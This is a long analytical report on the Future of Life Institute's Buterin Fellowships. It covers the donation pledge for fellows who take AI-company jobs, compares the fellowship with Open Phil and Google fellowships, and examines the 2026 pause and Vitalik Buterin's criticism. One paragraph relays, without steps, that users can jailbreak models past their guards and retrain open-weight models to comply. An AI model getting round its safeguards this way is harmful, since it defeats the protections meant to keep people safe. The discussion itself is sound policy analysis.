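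This leaves about two years in which FLI could have added the pledge. The 2023 post is also a summary, so it may have left the pledge out. The University at Albany omitted the pledge from its notice for the postdoctoral round that closed in January 2026, even though it listed the money, the mentor and the definition of eligible research. Because Granted AI's copy has no date, it doesn't prove that applicants for the class of 2026 saw the pledge before they applied.

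FLI could have asked earlier fellows to sign later, perhaps when it renewed their funding, but there is no public sign that it did.

### What would it cost?

AI companies pay enough to make this a very large donation. In November 2025, a commenter on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) said that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Someone who has just finished a PhD might get less.

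Suppose a fellow in California accepts such an offer, and assume it consists of $300,000 in salary and $250,000 in shares. Assume also that the fellow can sell the shares immediately, the whole donation is tax-deductible, and tax takes 40% of the remaining income. That rate is roughly right for a single person in California at this level of pay, though a real tax bill would be more complicated.

| | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
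|---|---|---|
| Salary and shares | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Donation | $0 | $275,000 |
| Tax at 40% of the rest | $220,000 | $110,000 |
| **Left over** | **$330,000** | **$165,000** |

One year's donation would exceed the $250,000 in stipends and research money that a PhD fellow can receive from FLI over five years.

Without the tax deduction, the fellow would still owe $220,000 in tax and would have only $55,000 left. The choice of charity therefore affects how much the fellow keeps. A fellow at Google DeepMind in London, for example, would want a charity that qualifies for British tax relief.

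### Shares that the fellow cannot sell

The fellow in the example is much worse off if the company is privately held and they can't sell their shares. This was a problem at Anthropic in late 2025, and may still be. An employee who commented on Carlsmith's post had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, but had not yet had a chance to sell any.

FLI's wording asks for half of gross compensation "each month", which works for a salary but not for shares. There are at least three ways to apply it:

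- The fellow donates half of the shares themselves. That leaves $150,000 of the salary, or $90,000 after tax, plus $125,000 in shares that the fellow can't spend. This assumes that the company allows the transfer and that no tax is due on the shares until they can be sold.
- The fellow donates their current value in cash. The total donation is then $275,000 out of a salary of $300,000, leaving $25,000 before tax. US law generally limits the deduction for cash gifts to 60% of income, so the fellow would still pay tax on $120,000. At 40% that is $48,000, which the fellow doesn't have.
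- The fellow waits for a chance to sell and donates half of the proceeds.

Waiting seems the most sensible option, and FLI would probably accept it, since a rule that bankrupts people does little good. But the shares could be worth far more or far less by then, and the fellow might have left the company years earlier.

Stock options make the timing harder still, and FLI doesn't specify which date counts. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If a fellow receives options on 1,000 shares at $50 when the shares are worth $50, exercising them immediately would bring no profit. If the price later reaches $150, the profit is $100,000, half of which is $50,000.

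A stock-market listing would eventually make the shares easier to sell, but employees often have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell. The Future of Life Institute has covered a backlash against Anthropic's IPO in its newsletter.

Anthropic's donation scheme could increase the effect of the pledge. According to the same employee, the company matched later employees' donations dollar for dollar, up to 25% of their shares. In the example, the match would add $62,500 a year if the agreed charity qualified. It would presumably not reduce what the fellow owes, because the pledge concerns the fellow's own pay.

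### How long do the donations last?

The two-year limit applies to when a fellow takes the job. FLI sets no end date for the donations.

A PhD student from the class of 2026 might complete the fellowship in June 2031, join OpenAI in June 2032 and stay for ten years on $550,000 a year. If the donations stop when the two-year window closes, the fellow would give $275,000 over one year. If the donations last as long as the job, the total would be $2.75 million. A fellow who waits until July 2033 to join would give nothing. The longer commitment would therefore give anybody planning a career at an AI company a strong reason to spend two years somewhere else first, which FLI might welcome.

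It is also unclear whether the pledge covers fellows who leave early. The window opens when a fellow completes the fellowship, but Treutlein and Jenner left for AI companies about halfway through the usual five years. A fellow bound by the pledge who did the same could argue that the window never opened. FLI surely didn't intend this, as it would exempt the people who leave soonest. It is similarly unclear whether the pledge covers internships and part-time work, which students often do before they finish.

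FLI's published terms include no penalty for breaking the pledge and no procedure for checking pay. By the time the pledge applies, FLI has normally stopped paying the fellow, so it has no payments to withhold. It could perhaps sue, since the fellow accepted money in return for the promise, but the law on this varies between countries and suing a former fellow would look very bad. In practice, the pledge probably depends on the fellow's honesty and reputation. The field is small enough that people will notice if a fellow joins Anthropic, but they won't know how much the fellow is paid.

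Both sides must agree on the charity. FLI doesn't explain what happens if they can't, or whether it could propose itself or BAIF. A private award agreement may settle some of these points. Shortlisted applicants for the class of 2026 could also have asked about them in their interviews.

### What if a company starts to support regulation?

Taken literally, the two tests would let a company keep racing and still fall outside the pledge if it pushed for strong binding regulation. But FLI also names five companies, and it doesn't explain how a company gets off the list. It is also unclear whether the company's position matters when the fellow signs, when the job starts, or throughout the job.

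In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, FLI's president, Tegmark (2025), compared strong regulation to the rules for medicines, which companies can't sell until they have run clinical trials and independent experts have approved the results. Voluntary commitments would clearly fail this standard, and a law that only made companies publish their safety plans probably would too.

Tegmark also described a simpler test. In October 2025, he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. None of them signed.

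This refusal is decent evidence that the companies did not want that particular ban, but weak evidence of how they view binding regulation in general. One OpenAI employee replied to Tegmark that AI needs thoughtful regulation, but that superintelligence has no agreed definition and a ban could push development into secrecy. Carlsmith favours the right kind of global ban, but he hadn't signed either because he had doubts about the condition on public support.

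Suppose Anthropic campaigned for a law that required outside testing and let a government block dangerous training runs, but still opposed a ban on superintelligence. It would have a good case for passing the medicines standard but would fail the standard of Tegmark's statement. A company might also praise such a law in public while its lobbyists tried to weaken it, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as "pushing".

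FLI would presumably decide, since the pledge depends on its assessment. That gives an advocacy group some power over a former fellow's income, and the fellow has no stated right of appeal. A dated list of companies, with reasons for each and a rule that the list on the day of hiring applies, would fix most of this.

### Does it remove the conflict of interest?

FLI says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Its worry is reasonable, because a researcher who hopes to earn half a million dollars at a company next year has a reason not to criticise it now, and one who already owns its shares loses money if it delays a product for safety reasons.

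The pledge reduces these incentives but leaves much of them in place. After donating half, the fellow in the example still earns $275,000 before tax ($150,000 in cash and $125,000 in shares), more than three times FLI's postdoctoral stipend of $80,000. If the aim is to stop researchers from having a stake in a company's success, it would be more direct to ask them to refuse shares and let them keep their full salaries, which would be $300,000 in the example.

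Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, faced this problem himself. A commenter named Adam argued that a person who evaluates an AI system shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares, at least at first, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and freedom. He also warned that lower pay for safety staff could make their jobs less attractive than jobs making AI more capable. FLI's pledge avoids part of this problem because it treats both kinds of job alike, but it gives a fellow no financial reason to prefer the safety team.

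Money may not be the main source of bias, either. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought that colleagues, status and the fear of saying something wrong affected their judgement far more than their shares did. Another commenter replied that people often don't notice what influences them. That is true, but it applies to social pressures as well as to money. The pledge can reduce the social pressures only by discouraging people from taking the job.

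### Are safety jobs at AI companies harmful?

FLI also considers the jobs themselves harmful, so the conflict of interest can't fully explain the pledge. The argument is that safety work can help a company compete. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and which made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. The 2025 essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues more broadly that the company's early researchers significantly sped up AI development while giving flawed safety reasons for their choices.

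A safety team may also have little power when its advice is expensive to follow. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter issue *Where are the safety teams?* reported that AI companies were sacrificing safety to compete with each other. If so, a fellow on a safety team might make the company look responsible without making it much safer.

Carlsmith makes the best case against FLI's position, partly because he agrees with so much of it. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, thinks no company has an adequate plan, and says a wiser world wouldn't let any of them build superintelligence. But he argues that in the actual world, AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can. They can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, and support regulation with the credibility of an industry leader. He thinks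 Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is not very confident.

Carlsmith also distinguishes a company's effect from that of one employee. A new employee normally adds a little to whatever the company is doing, so joining a harmful company is harmful by default. But the good a person's own work does can outweigh that harm. Carlsmith cites Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, as people who seem right to work there.

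Even some harsh critics of Anthropic don't go as far as FLI. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin urges people not to help Anthropic make AI more capable, but has no strong view on alignment work there.

Carlsmith's argument depends on the company acting on what its safety researchers find. He is wary of plans that need Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business, and those are the cases that matter most. He also concedes that Anthropic already employs much of the field's safety talent. This probably gives FLI its strongest argument, because a Buterin fellow can by definition do the research elsewhere. A fellow who joins adds one more safety researcher to a company that already has many, and leaves universities with one fewer possible supervisor.

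Still, "net negative" is too sweeping a judgment of every safety job at five companies. A fellow who needs access to unreleased models to test a method for catching deception might do far more good inside one of them. The pledge at least allows that fellow to take the job, but only by giving up half the salary. Someone with savings can live well on half of a very high salary, while someone with debts or relatives to support may have to turn down the job or the fellowship.

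No fellow or applicant appears to have discussed the pledge publicly, and without application numbers for the later rounds, it is impossible to tell whether it deterred anyone from applying.

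## How do these fellowships differ from earlier ones for machine-learning researchers?

The closest earlier equivalent was the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded it to five classes of PhD students from 2018 to 2022. It paid about the same as FLI's PhD fellowship, but applicants did not have to propose research on safety. Google's PhD fellowship does not require this either. In 2022, however, Open Philanthropy and FLI chose five of the same people, so the safety requirement may have had less effect on who won than one might expect.

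### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was for students interested in "any research topic within AI", according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Open Philanthropy looked for students with academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning who hoped to make AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. Fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable.

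An interest in AI's long-term effects is a much looser test than FLI's definition, because a student who expected AI to transform medicine could pass it without thinking about extinction. Open Philanthropy itself thought AI could change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did, and that this would most likely make people better off, although it also saw significant risks.

The fellows worked on correspondingly varied subjects. Noam Brown, in the class of 2018, had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top players at no-limit poker. The 2019 class, described in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, included Aidan Gomez, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and Smitha Milli, who studied how a system can learn what people want when their choices are irrational. In 2020, Open Philanthropy chose Dan Hendrycks, who worked on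 the components of safe AI, and Stanislav Fort, whose interests included X-ray astrophysics.

Catherine, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, wrote in a forum discussion that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". Someone replied that the justification for funding them must then be quite different.

FLI's definition would almost certainly have ruled out Gomez's project. Gomez later co-founded the AI company Cohere, and Brown worked on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models. A funder worried about the speed of AI development might regret both awards, though the two students would surely have done well without them.

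### What did Open Philanthropy spend per fellow?

Open Philanthropy published an estimated cost for each class, covering up to five years of support.

| Class | Fellows | Total | Per fellow | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 | Over 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 | Over 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | Over 380 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 397 |
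| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 | Not given |

The totals are approximate because tuition and exchange rates change. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, for example, gives a total of $1,135,000 for the 2018 class, which is $110,000 less.

The number of fellows in 2021 is also uncertain. Open Philanthropy gives a funding total for four fellows but publishes biographies of five, while Good Ventures records $1.3 million for five. One student may have given up the award, or Open Philanthropy may not have updated its total. The cost per fellow is about the same either way, $250,000 or $260,000.

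Differences in funding between classes depend a lot on how far along the students already were in their PhDs. Under the 2020 terms, support lasted until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so a new student could receive five years of support and a third-year student only about three. Five years of stipend and research money came to $250,000 before tuition. The 2018 average is well below that, probably because most of that class had already started their PhDs.

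The 2022 figure is not comparable with the others, because FLI paid half the cost of five of the 11 fellows. Open Philanthropy does not specify whether its $1.84 million includes FLI's half. It probably doesn't, since the other totals are for Open Philanthropy's own grants. In that case it paid for six full awards and five half awards, or 8.5 in all:

$1,840,000 / 8.5 ≈ $216,000

That is close to the 2020 figure, but it is only a rough guide because one of the 11, Adam Gleave, was already in the fifth year of a PhD and probably needed much less money than a new student.

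Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 5% of applicants in each class with a published figure, and about 1% in 2021. FLI accepted 9% or 10% in its first round. Far more students can propose a good project in machine learning than on existential safety, so Open Philanthropy had many more applicants to turn down, and FLI's higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that it had lower standards.

### Google's PhD fellowship

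Google's fellowship covers computer science as a whole, from quantum computing to programming languages. Students cannot apply directly. In the United States and Canada, each university can nominate up to four students who have finished their coursework. Google judges nominees on their research proposal and its likely impact, their academic record and their leadership potential.

An AI safety project could win a Google fellowship, because Google's list of subjects includes the safety of AI systems. But a student could also propose a better recommender system or a faster chip. The research should align with Google's AI Principles, which limit what students do but don't require them to work on safety.

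Since 2025, Google has paid new fellows in the United States and Canada $85,000 a year for up to two years to cover tuition, living costs and travel. After tuition, this leaves $70,000 at a university that charges $15,000 and $25,000 at one that charges $60,000, compared with FLI's $50,000 for stipend and research. FLI pays for five years, so its award is worth more over a whole PhD, but Google's may be worth more to a student near the end of a degree at a university with low tuition.

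AI companies have since started fellowships for safety research. OpenAI launched one for outside researchers in 2026, and Anthropic already ran a similar programme, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). OpenAI offers a monthly stipend, computing support and mentorship, but no access to its internal systems. Neither programme replaces several years of PhD funding, and a researcher whose stipend comes from OpenAI has the kind of conflict of interest that FLI wants to avoid.

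### How the three PhD awards compare

| | Buterin PhD Fellowship | Open Phil AI Fellowship | Google PhD Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| What applicants must argue | The research could help reduce existential risk from AI | They care about AI's long-term effects | The research is innovative and relevant to Google's subjects |
| Freedom to change topic | Within AI existential safety | Very broad | Not specified |
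| Pay in the US | Up to $40,000 a year, tuition and $10,000 for research | $40,000 a year, tuition and $10,000 for research | $85,000 a year, including tuition |
| Length | Five years, extension possible | Up to five years, renewal possible | Up to two years |
| Community | Events and a public list of researchers | Gatherings once or twice a year | None listed |
| Condition on later jobs | Donation pledge, in the latest terms | None listed | None listed |

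FLI's terms are so close to Open Philanthropy's that FLI probably copied them or worked them out with Open Philanthropy. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) gave a deadline of 29 October 2021, with letters of recommendation due a week later, and FLI had the same deadlines for its first PhD round.

But the two funders treated students who already had funding differently. Bergal invited them to apply if they liked the fellowship's mission and community, so Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for a student to join a group even when the money changed little. FLI wanted current students to show that they could not otherwise fund their existential safety research, because it was trying to pay for work that would not happen without its support.

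The freedom to change topic matters most to a student whose views about AI risk change. An Open Phil fellow who decided in year three that the danger was exaggerated could switch to medical AI without breaking the terms. A Buterin fellow who did the same would struggle to justify the change in the annual progress report. Buterin fellows do seem to have plenty of freedom within existential safety, as Anwar and Casper both changed topics substantially.

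The fellowships differ even more over jobs at AI companies. Chris Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2018, and Gomez was a student researcher at Google Brain. FLI's donation pledge now makes such jobs far less attractive to its fellows. The pledge probably came too late to affect the students who held both fellowships in 2022.

### The five joint awards

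Five of the 11 Open Phil fellows in 2022 were also Buterin fellows, and the two funders split the cost equally. All five were PhD fellows, although Open Philanthropy mistakenly calls them "Postdoctoral Fellows". Its biographies describe them as current or incoming PhD students, and Jones lists them among FLI's PhD fellows.

| Open Phil fellow, 2022 | Also a Buterin fellow? | Stage | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
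| Usman Anwar | Yes | Already enrolled | AI that learns from people and other AI systems |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | Yes | Incoming | Aligning AI with human preferences when mistakes are costly |
| Erik Jenner | Yes | Incoming | Alignment methods for arbitrarily powerful systems |
| Zhijing Jin | Yes | Already enrolled | Causality and language models |
| Johannes Treutlein | Yes | Incoming | Objectives that stay the same in new situations |
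| Maksym Andriushchenko | No | Already enrolled | Robustness to deliberately misleading inputs |
| Adam Gleave | No | Fifth year | Robustness and learning human values |
| Qian Huang | No | First year | Making machine reasoning more like human reasoning |
| Daniel Kunin | No | Already enrolled | The physics of how neural networks learn |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | No | Already enrolled | Aligning AI with human values |
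| Lauro Langosco | No | Already enrolled | AI alignment |

FLI's $161,865 grant to Good Ventures fits this arrangement well. If it covered FLI's half for all five students for one year, the full cost per student was

$161,865 × 2 / 5 = $64,746

That would be $50,000 for stipend and research, plus about $14,700 for tuition. This is a plausible average for two students at Berkeley and three in Europe, although stipends outside the US may have differed.

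Knowing that there were five joint awards also narrows the earlier estimate of what the Buterin Fellowships cost FLI, from $4.4–9.9 million to $5.4–9.1 million. The new estimate uses the same assumptions and counts all 17 PhD fellows and four postdocs, with Open Philanthropy paying half the cost for five of the PhD fellows.

### Did the safety requirement change who was chosen?

At least three of the six students whom only Open Philanthropy funded could have written a strong application to FLI. Langosco worked on alignment with David Krueger, who also advised Anwar. Laidlaw studied alignment with Stuart Russell, who advised Jenner and Treutlein. Gleave had shown that one AI player can make another fail by behaving in seemingly random ways, and was investigating whether much stronger systems had the same weakness. Andriushchenko and Huang would have needed to explain how their work applied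 to existential risk. Kunin would probably have had the most difficulty, because a theory of how networks learn could help make AI more capable as easily as it could help make it safer.

The descriptions of Jin's research are the opposite of what the funders' requirements would suggest. Jones, writing for the funder with the safety requirement, described Jin's research as language technology for social good and causality. Open Philanthropy, which had no such requirement, described the same kind of work as a contribution to alignment. Research summaries are evidently a poor guide to what a student does.

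An overlap of five is far too large to be chance. Suppose Open Philanthropy had 400 applicants in 2022, about as many as the year before, and everyone who applied to FLI also applied there. If it had picked its 11 fellows at random, the expected number among FLI's eight PhD fellows would be

8 × 11 / 400 = 0.22

So the two funders must have valued similar things or discussed whom to fund. They had to talk at some point to arrange the split, but it isn't clear whether that was before or after each had chosen.

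The differences between the two groups may reflect eligibility more than subject. Three of the five joint fellows were about to start a PhD, compared with none of the other six. FLI's award was mainly for new students, and its rule about other funding may have kept out some current students. Gleave was already in the fifth year of a PhD and was an unlikely candidate whatever the topic. Some of the other six may never have applied to FLI.

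The three Buterin PhD fellows without a joint award, Casper, Pan and Erik Jones, worked on interpretability, robustness and alignment. All three topics were on Open Philanthropy's list of promising topics, so the broad mandate can't explain why they weren't Open Philanthropy fellows. They may not have applied, or the competition may have been too strong.

The earlier Open Phil classes suggest a bigger effect. One crude measure is the number of biographies that mention aligning AI, or its reasoning, with people. That was none of seven in 2018, one of eight in 2019, one of ten in 2020, one of five in 2021 and seven of 11 in 2022. Without the five joint fellows, the 2022 count was still three of six.

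This measure misses people like Gleave and Treutlein, who worked on alignment problems without using the word, and "alignment" had also become a more fashionable term by 2022. Still, the change is large. A safety requirement would probably have excluded much of the class of 2018, but by 2022 Open Philanthropy was choosing many safety researchers without such a requirement. More good students were interested in safety by then, and Open Philanthropy's list of suggested topics, which centred on alignment, may have attracted them.

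### The case for backing talent

Open Philanthropy's main argument was that a funder can't know in advance which research will matter. It said its aim was "to enable excellent researchers to think through for themselves" what to work on, and it encouraged applications on topics it had not listed. It also warned that the papers it cited were skewed towards recent work and towards researchers its staff had talked to. A student who treated such a list as instructions could spend five years on research limited by the gaps in one funder's knowledge.

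The fellowship was also a way to recruit people. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, gave a talk called *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) before the first class of fellows. He argued that machine learning already had people with the skills alignment needed, but that the field was stuck. It needed professors to host students, students who wanted to work on the problem, and workshops where they could meet, and each was hard to get without the others. Dewey wanted to find skilled PhD students and get them thinking about alignment as early as possible.

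Open Philanthropy had a safety purpose, though it didn't require one from applicants. It hoped that talented people would come to care about the problem once they had time and the right people around them. Dewey admitted that the fellowship would be experimental. Nobody can test which grants improved the long-term future, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing.

A broad fellowship may also attract less controversy, because funding excellent machine-learning students can build a field without adding much to the publicity about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that such publicity had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage and could lead to bad regulation.

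### The case for requiring a safety purpose

Gilgallon wrote that FLI's grants programme would support work designed to reduce existential risk "directly". On this view, it makes little sense to fund a brilliant student's research on poker or astrophysics in the hope that they will change subject later.

Open Philanthropy also saw a need for more targeted support, and in 2018 it gave about $159,000 in scholarships to two other students as part of an effort to expand technical AI safety. It said it wanted to support people who were "value-aligned and qualified", so it considered their motives as well as their ability.

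The choice between the two approaches depends on how much each changes what students do. Suppose each funder backs 100 students, and take the following invented numbers:

| | Would work on safety anyway | Work on safety with the fellowship | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad fellowship | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Fellowship with a safety requirement | 75 | 90 | 15 |

The broad fellowship ends with far fewer safety researchers but adds more who wouldn't have done the work otherwise. If only 60 of the students in the second row would have done the work anyway, the gain there rises to 30 and becomes the larger of the two. FLI's rule about current students without other funding makes sense because it favours people whose research depends on the award. The comparison leaves out the quality of the research and any harm from broad fellows who make AI more capable.

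Neither funder has published the figures needed to fill in this table properly, but the direction of change is fairly clear.

In 2018, few strong students were already working on safety, so a funder that wanted the best people had to look more widely. By 2021, FLI had plenty of good applicants even though it required a proposal on existential safety. FLI therefore lost much less talent by requiring a focus on safety than Open Philanthropy would have in 2018. Open Philanthropy later became more specific too, and its 2025 *Request for Proposals* invited applications for technical AI safety research.

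## Why did FLI stop taking applications in 2026?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has not given a specific reason. It announced in 2026 that it would take no fellowship applications that autumn because it was "taking a pause to reflect on the program and reassess its direction". On 13 March that year, Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI's political work. There is no evidence that either event caused the other, and it isn't certain which came first.

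### The notice

By 1 August 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had posted a notice on its fellowships page that applications were paused. It presumably did so after 5 January, when the last postdoctoral round closed. The pause applies to the PhD and postdoctoral Buterin Fellowships and to the separate PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance.

FLI gave no timetable and advised prospective applicants to "plan accordingly". The notice was still up in mid-October. As of early December, FLI does not appear to have announced a restart or a permanent closure. If applications reopened in autumn 2027, the new PhD students would probably start in autumn 2028, two years after the 2026 class.

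The rest of the notice praises the fellows. FLI wrote that they had gone on to join "leading institutions" and that it was "immensely proud of everything they have accomplished". This is probably just polite wording, and it is weak evidence of how FLI rates the programme's results. Taken literally, "everything" would include the jobs that half of the first PhD class took at AI companies, which FLI considers harmful on balance.

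### What happens to the current fellows?

FLI's notice is about new applications and doesn't mention funding for existing fellows. While the notice was up, FLI's PhD page still listed five years of funding, with a possible extension, so PhD fellows in the class of 2026 would normally expect support until about 2031. This suggests that FLI will keep its existing promises, but it has not said so.

The Future of Life Institute's accounts don't make clear why it stopped taking applications. At the end of 2025, it owed only $43,000 in grants, less than one PhD fellow's stipend and research money for a year. But it had recently promised five years of support to two PhD fellows in the class of 2025, and four more years for both would cost $400,000 before tuition.

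The gap could have an innocent explanation. FLI records a conditional grant as an expense only when the recipient meets the conditions, and PhD fellows have to send annual progress reports, so FLI may not count future years of funding as debts. Another organisation, such as BAIF, may also hold some of the money. But all of FLI's own $4.3 million in net assets was available for general use, so donors had not reserved any of it for fellows.

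FLI seems unlikely to cut off current fellows. Doing so would save very little compared with its budget and damage its reputation among the researchers it wants to support. Postdocs are at slightly more risk than PhD students because FLI renews their funding each year.

### Buterin's criticism

Buterin published his statement on X. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he had often seen posts mentioning his donation and "connecting me to various policy actions that they take". He wanted people to understand that giving FLI money did not mean he helped make its policies or agreed with them.

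He said that FLI had originally shown him a plan to reduce all the major existential risks, including those from biology, nuclear weapons and AI. The plan also covered peace and "pro-epistemics", which means helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them. In his view, FLI had since moved to cultural and political action, which was quite different from the plan he had supported.

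His memory of the plan fits what FLI published at the time. The grants programme it announced in July 2021 included international cooperation as well as AI. FLI also carried out some of the broader plan, at least early on. In 2022, it gave nearly $3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which fits the "pro-epistemics" part.

Buterin worried most about "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools", as CryptoPotato quotes him. He thought it could cause a backlash, or solve problems in a way that was "both authoritarian and fragile" even if nobody intended that. His own gift had created one of these pools, after FLI sold its SHIB for far more than he expected.

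His example was biosafety. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes him as saying that FLI's primary approach was to put guards into AI models and machines that make biological material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile". A user can sometimes jailbreak a model by wording a request so that it gets past the guards, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to comply.

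The political danger follows from the technical one. If a government relies entirely on these guards and then discovers that people can remove them from any model they can download, it may ban open-source AI. It may then even help one trusted company dominate the world, so that nobody else can build a model without guards. Buterin thought this kind of strategy could easily backfire by turning everyone else into an enemy.

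The first part of this argument is strong for safeguards that developers add after training, but weaker for the training-data filtering that Casper helped test, which withstood retraining much better. Imperfect safeguards can also be useful if they stop careless or unskilled people and other protections deal with the rest. Buterin objected to "putting all your eggs" into one approach, so he might accept safeguards as one layer among several.

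In the second part, Buterin warns about where a policy might lead, and the warning doesn't match FLI's current position very well. FLI doesn't back a "good-guy" AI company, discourages its fellows from joining the leading companies, and takes no donations from AI companies. But Buterin could reply that an advocacy group doesn't control what governments do with its ideas. A law that FLI supported as a limit on all companies could still protect the largest one, for example because small developers can't afford to comply.

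Buterin prefers to develop technology that helps people defend themselves. He said he had recently put about $40 million into research on secure hardware and systems for privacy and cybersecurity. This research could make it harder for criminals, governments or a misbehaving AI system to break into computers. It would do less about the danger that worries FLI most, which is a company building an AI system that nobody can control.

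He did support some of FLI's public work. He called the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement FLI supported about keeping people in charge of AI, a "very good philosophical path forward". The declaration is itself cultural and political advocacy, so his disagreement seems to be about which campaigns FLI runs and how much money and political power it puts behind them.

### FLI's response

According to Buterin, FLI justified the change by saying that artificial general intelligence had become a pressing concern since 2021 and that FLI had to counter the large lobbying budgets of AI companies.

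This is a reasonable argument for spending more on politics. A technical method for making AI safe helps only if companies use it, and they may not use an expensive one unless a law requires it. But the argument doesn't fully answer Buterin, who worried about what a well-funded campaign might do even if there were good reasons for it.

Buterin and FLI agree that he does not control the organization. On its finances page, FLI describes his gift as unconditional and says that he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. FLI probably didn't write this in reply to his post, because the same words about his role appear in an earlier version of the page, which has unaudited spending figures for 2024.

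It is fair to say that Buterin supported a different plan, but that the gift left FLI free to change its plans.

### Did FLI's spending shift towards advocacy?

FLI's audited accounts for 2023 through 2025 provide a partial test. In the figures below, which come from those accounts, amounts are rounded and percentages are shares of each year's total.

| Spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
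| Grants to charities | $9.2m (56%) | $7.3m (42%) | $26.7m (58%) |
| Marketing and communications | $1.0m (6%) | $1.9m (11%) | $5.8m (13%) |
| Contracts and awards | $0.7m (4%) | $1.2m (7%) | $2.0m (4%) |
| Payroll | $2.6m (16%) | $3.6m (20%) | $5.0m (11%) |
| Everything else | $2.9m (18%) | $3.5m (20%) | $6.7m (14%) |
| **Total** | **$16.3m** | **$17.4m** | **$46.2m** |

FLI's spending on marketing and communications grew sixfold from 2023 to 2025 and doubled as a share of its total spending, which supports Buterin's description. But grants to charities nearly tripled over the same period and their share rose slightly, so FLI did not pay for its campaigns by giving away less. In 2025 it spent more than four times as much on grants as on marketing.

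The spending categories in FLI's accounts are too broad to show much more about its shift to advocacy. A grant to a charity could pay for a laboratory, a policy institute or an advertising campaign, and the 2025 accounts don't name the recipients. If many of the grants went to groups that campaign, the shift would be larger than the marketing figure suggests, but if most went to technical research, it would look more like FLI had added advocacy to its research funding than replaced it. The payroll figure also combines staff who lobby with staff who run grants.

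"Contracts and awards" is especially hard to interpret, and FLI itself has classified it in different ways. Its finances page for 2024 put 49% of spending under grants to other organisations, which matches the accounts only if contracts and awards are included:

($7.26 million + $1.19 million) / $17.40 million ≈ 49%

For 2025, FLI combined contracts and awards with professional fees. Payments to fellows could be in this category, among the grants, or in another organisation's accounts.

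The table also starts too late to show whether FLI shifted from its 2021 plan. In March 2023, FLI published its open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the first year shown already includes a major public campaign. The 2022 accounts are a poor starting point because FLI gave away hundreds of millions of dollars that year, much of it to set up related organisations.

FLI's public presence points more clearly towards advocacy. In early December 2026, its home page had the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and listed four recent projects. FLI classed the Pro-Human Assembly, the Pro-Human AI Declaration and Protect What's Human as communications, and its AI Safety Index as policy and research. A home page naturally features campaigns that the public can join, so this is better evidence of what FLI wants visitors to notice than of how it spends its money.

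### Which reasons for the pause are plausible?

**A change of strategy** is the best-supported explanation, since FLI said it was reassessing the programme's direction. The growth of its public campaigns and the pledge about company jobs also suggest that its priorities have changed since 2021. FLI may have decided that training researchers who then join AI companies does not help enough. But it also paused the governance fellowship, which has no such pledge and seems to suit an organisation moving towards policy. A broad review of all fellowships is therefore more likely than a simple switch from technical research to politics.

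**Cost** is a less convincing explanation. By the earlier estimates, a PhD fellow costs $60,000 to $110,000 a year including tuition, so a class of two would cost $120,000 to $220,000 a year, or 0.3% to 0.5% of what FLI spent in 2025.

The cost argument is stronger if it is about how long the money will last. FLI had $2.9 million in cash at the end of 2025 and depended on the Lightcone Foundation for nearly all its income. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022 and gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025. If Lightcone received no other income and gave FLI nothing before 2025, it would have about $102 million left, enough for a little over two years at the same rate. Investment gains could easily extend this, and other grants would shorten it. An organisation in that position might hesitate to promise a student five years of support, but FLI has not mentioned money as a reason.

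The Cooperative AI Foundation has also recently cut the most expensive part of its support, though this is not evidence about FLI's motives. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, for students who work on cooperation problems involving AI systems, will no longer pay tuition or living stipends. Fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, plus small equipment grants. FLI could support at least seven students this way for the price of one current fellow, but only students who already had a salary or stipend could make much use of it.

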